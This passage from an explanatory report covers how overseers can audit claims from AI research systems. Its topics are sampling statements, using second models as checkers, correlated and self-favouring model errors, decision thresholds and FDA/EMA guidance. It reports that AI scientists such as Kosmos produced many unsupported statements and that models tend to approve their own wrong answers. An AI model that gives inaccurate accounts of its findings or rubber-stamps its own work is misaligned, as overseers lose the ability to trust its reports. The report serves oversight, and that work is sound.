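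An agent that thinks of new claims as it goes has no fixed M, and *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) develops versions for that case. No such correction helps if the p-values are wrong. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the example of an agent whose code accidentally trains a model on the data meant for testing it, which makes the p-values too small. According to *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), research on AI scientists, including Kosmos and Google's co-scientist, has not systematically assessed how reliable these systems' findings are.

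### How many statements to read

Checking every statement in a long report can take weeks, but a random sample can limit the share that are wrong. If at least 5 percent of the statements are wrong, the chance that 59 randomly chosen ones are all correct is at most 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8 percent. An auditor who finds no error in 59 can therefore be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent are wrong. For any other limit, the number of statements to read is

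n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − limit)

rounded up. A limit of 20 percent takes 14 statements without an error, and a limit of 1 percent takes 299. An auditor who wants to allow for one error at the 5 percent limit has to plan for 93 statements from the start.

An overseer can usually expose a bad report by checking a small random sample of its statements. In their audit, Kosmos's developers found that about 21 percent of statements were unsupported. At that rate, a random sample of ten would include at least one unsupported statement about nine times in ten.

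The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every error. An auditor who notices only 80 percent of errors, and finds none in 59 statements, can conclude only that fewer than 6.25 percent are wrong, rather than fewer than 5 percent. Sampling each kind of statement separately also works better, since Kosmos's synthesis statements failed checking nearly three times as often as its statements about data. To judge the system rather than one report, the auditor should sample from many reports, because statements in the same report can share a mistake.

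An overseer who is about to act on a claim should check all of its premises and only a sample of the report's other statements. A report could be 98 percent accurate and still misstate the one finding that the whole argument depends on.

### Using one AI system to check another

Human checking is slow, so an overseer may want to give the work to a second AI system. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well this works on 718 claims from expert-maintained databases, 531 of them about molecular biology. One was "CSK directly activates SRC", which is false because CSK inhibits SRC. Each system could answer that a claim was supported by the literature, refuted by it, or uncertain.

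The table shows the share of wrong verdicts on the biology claims, with the share of "uncertain" answers in brackets. Codex and Claude Code are general-purpose agents that were given tools for searching papers. Ai and colleagues built ProClaim, which keeps a running record of relevant facts and their sources and uses it to decide what to search for next. All five rows use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer among the best.

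| Checker | Protein interactions (101 claims) | Signals between cells (305) | Gene regulation (125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without a search | 11% (26%) | 22% (25%) | 13% (66%) |
| Model given five abstracts | 24% (10%) | 40% (12%) | 34% (6%) |
| Codex | 10% (4%) | 23% (3%) | 11% (10%) |
| Claude Code | 13% (4%) | 21% (5%) | 8% (10%) |
| ProClaim | 8% (12%) | 17% (5%) | 14% (14%) |

The model was wrong more often when given five abstracts than when given none. It labeled fewer claims "uncertain" and, according to Ai and colleagues, tended to treat a lack of support in a few abstracts as a refutation. The agents that searched repeatedly did much better, but even ProClaim was wrong on about one biology claim in seven. An ordinary list of premises may be easier to check than these test claims, because Ai and colleagues removed many claims that a small model could already answer.

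These checkers are suitable for checking premises, but not the proposed connection. Ai and colleagues told them to answer "refute" if they searched thoroughly and found nothing to support a claim. That rule is reasonable for a premise, which should have published support. But no paper states a new connection, so a checker that followed the rule would reject every discovery.

A second model is also less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which would explain part of the gap. More worryingly, the more accurate models shared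 more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI judges make the same errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had three leading models check other agents' work and found that their errors overlapped by only 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding. That may still be more than chance. Two models that each err independently on 20 percent of items would both be wrong on about 11 percent of the items that either gets wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors.

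Asking a model to check its own work is unreliable. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, gave six small models questions about medical images and then asked them to judge the answers. On average, the models accepted 71 percent of the wrong answers they had committed to. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, even though it wasn't told who had written it. Having the models start again without seeing the answer did not help much, since they repeated the same error, or a compatible one, 79 percent of the time.

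The remedy that Jin and colleagues found is worth copying, even though current agents reading papers should do better than small models reading scans. They had the model identify an observation that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival one, then look for that observation with both answers hidden. To check a premise about fish oil this way, an overseer would give the checker the paper and ask what happened to blood viscosity, without mentioning the first system's claim.

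The generator and the checker can also share sources. *Biomedical Hypothesis Explainability with Graph-Based Context Retrieval* (Tyagin, Valipour and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explains proposed connections using abstracts from MEDLINE. A program called AGATHA, also trained on MEDLINE, checks each statement, and the system rewrites the explanation when AGATHA rejects one. With one language model, this reduced the error rate from 4.6 to 2.0 percent. But AGATHA also determined what counted as an error, so the lower rate mainly shows that the explanations agreed with AGATHA more often. If a false finding is common in MEDLINE, both programs are likely to treat it as true.

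An overseer can measure a checker's false-positive rate by planting errors, such as real premises with the direction reversed. If the checker passes 10 of 50 planted errors, its false-positive rate for that kind of error is about 20 percent. This test cannot measure how often the checker accepts a mistake found throughout the literature.

### How sure an overseer needs to be

No check brings certainty, and the confidence an overseer needs depends on the action. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, in the sense that the action would work. Acting brings a net benefit if the claim is true and a net harm if it is false. On average, acting is better than doing nothing when

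p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm

which rearranges to

p > harm / (benefit + harm)

Suppose an assay (a simple laboratory test) costs $10,000, and a true lead would bring the laboratory $490,000 of net benefit. The threshold is 10,000 / 500,000, or 2 percent. For a trial that costs $5 million and would bring $20 million of net benefit, the threshold is 5 / 25, or 20 percent.

Doctors can also prescribe an approved drug off-label, meaning for a use the regulator has not approved. A risky drug might give a patient one extra month of good health if the claim is true, but take away three months through side effects if it is false. Prescribing it would then help on average only if the claim is more than 75 percent likely to be true. This threshold would be far lower for fish oil, which is fairly harmless, or for a dying patient with no other treatment left. The amounts are illustrative, but the order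 of the thresholds is typical.

A claim with a 5 percent chance of being true therefore justifies running the assay but not the trial. If a positive assay result multiplies the odds by 16, as in the test imagined earlier, the chance rises to about 46 percent, which is enough to justify the trial but still not the treatment.

The formula treats benefit and harm as if they fell on the same person. In a trial, the sponsor may gain the money while the volunteers bear the risk, so an ethics board has to weigh the volunteers' interests separately. The harm may also be hard to foresee. A doctor who thought flecainide was at worst useless would have set the threshold much too low.

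### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also bases the evidence it wants on the consequences of a mistake. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) sets out seven steps for a company submitting results from an AI model. The company defines the question and the model's role, assesses the risk, plans how to show the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) explains that the risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model relative to other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be.

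The framework is not binding. Its pages are marked "Draft — Not for Implementation", and Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, still described it as a draft in February 2026. The publication list in FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* includes only the January 2025 version. In July, Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. FDA (2026) now uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order, which may affect searches for later rules.

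In a 2024 reflection paper, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) described AI in drug discovery as fairly low-risk, because a poor model mostly hurts the company using it. The EMA expects higher standards when the results form part of the evidence for approval. In January 2026, the EMA and the US Food and Drug Administration published ten shared principles for using AI in drug development.

Neither agency checks most AI-generated proposals. Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the FDA draft covers only models that support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, so it does not apply to a laboratory choosing what to test next. A company that wants approval for a new use of a drug still needs evidence from patients, however it got the idea.

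### When there are more claims than anyone can test

The 2 percent threshold for an assay applies only if the laboratory has no better use for its time. But AI systems can produce proposals much faster than laboratories can test them, so a backlog is likely.

When a laboratory has a backlog, testing one proposal means not testing another. If it has 100 proposals above the 2 percent threshold and can run only five assays, it should test the five with the highest expected benefit, and a proposal with a 3 percent chance may no longer qualify.

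The order of the quick checks also matters. When one failure is enough to reject a proposal, the best check to start with is the one that takes the least time per proposal rejected, even if another check is quicker. Suppose opening the sources takes two hours and rejects 30 percent of proposals, while searching for prior art takes three hours and rejects 60 percent. If the two checks are independent, starting with the search takes an average of 3.8 hours per proposal, compared with 4.1 for starting with the sources. In either order, 28 of 100 proposals survive, and a laboratory that can run five assays needs a specialist to rule out most of those.
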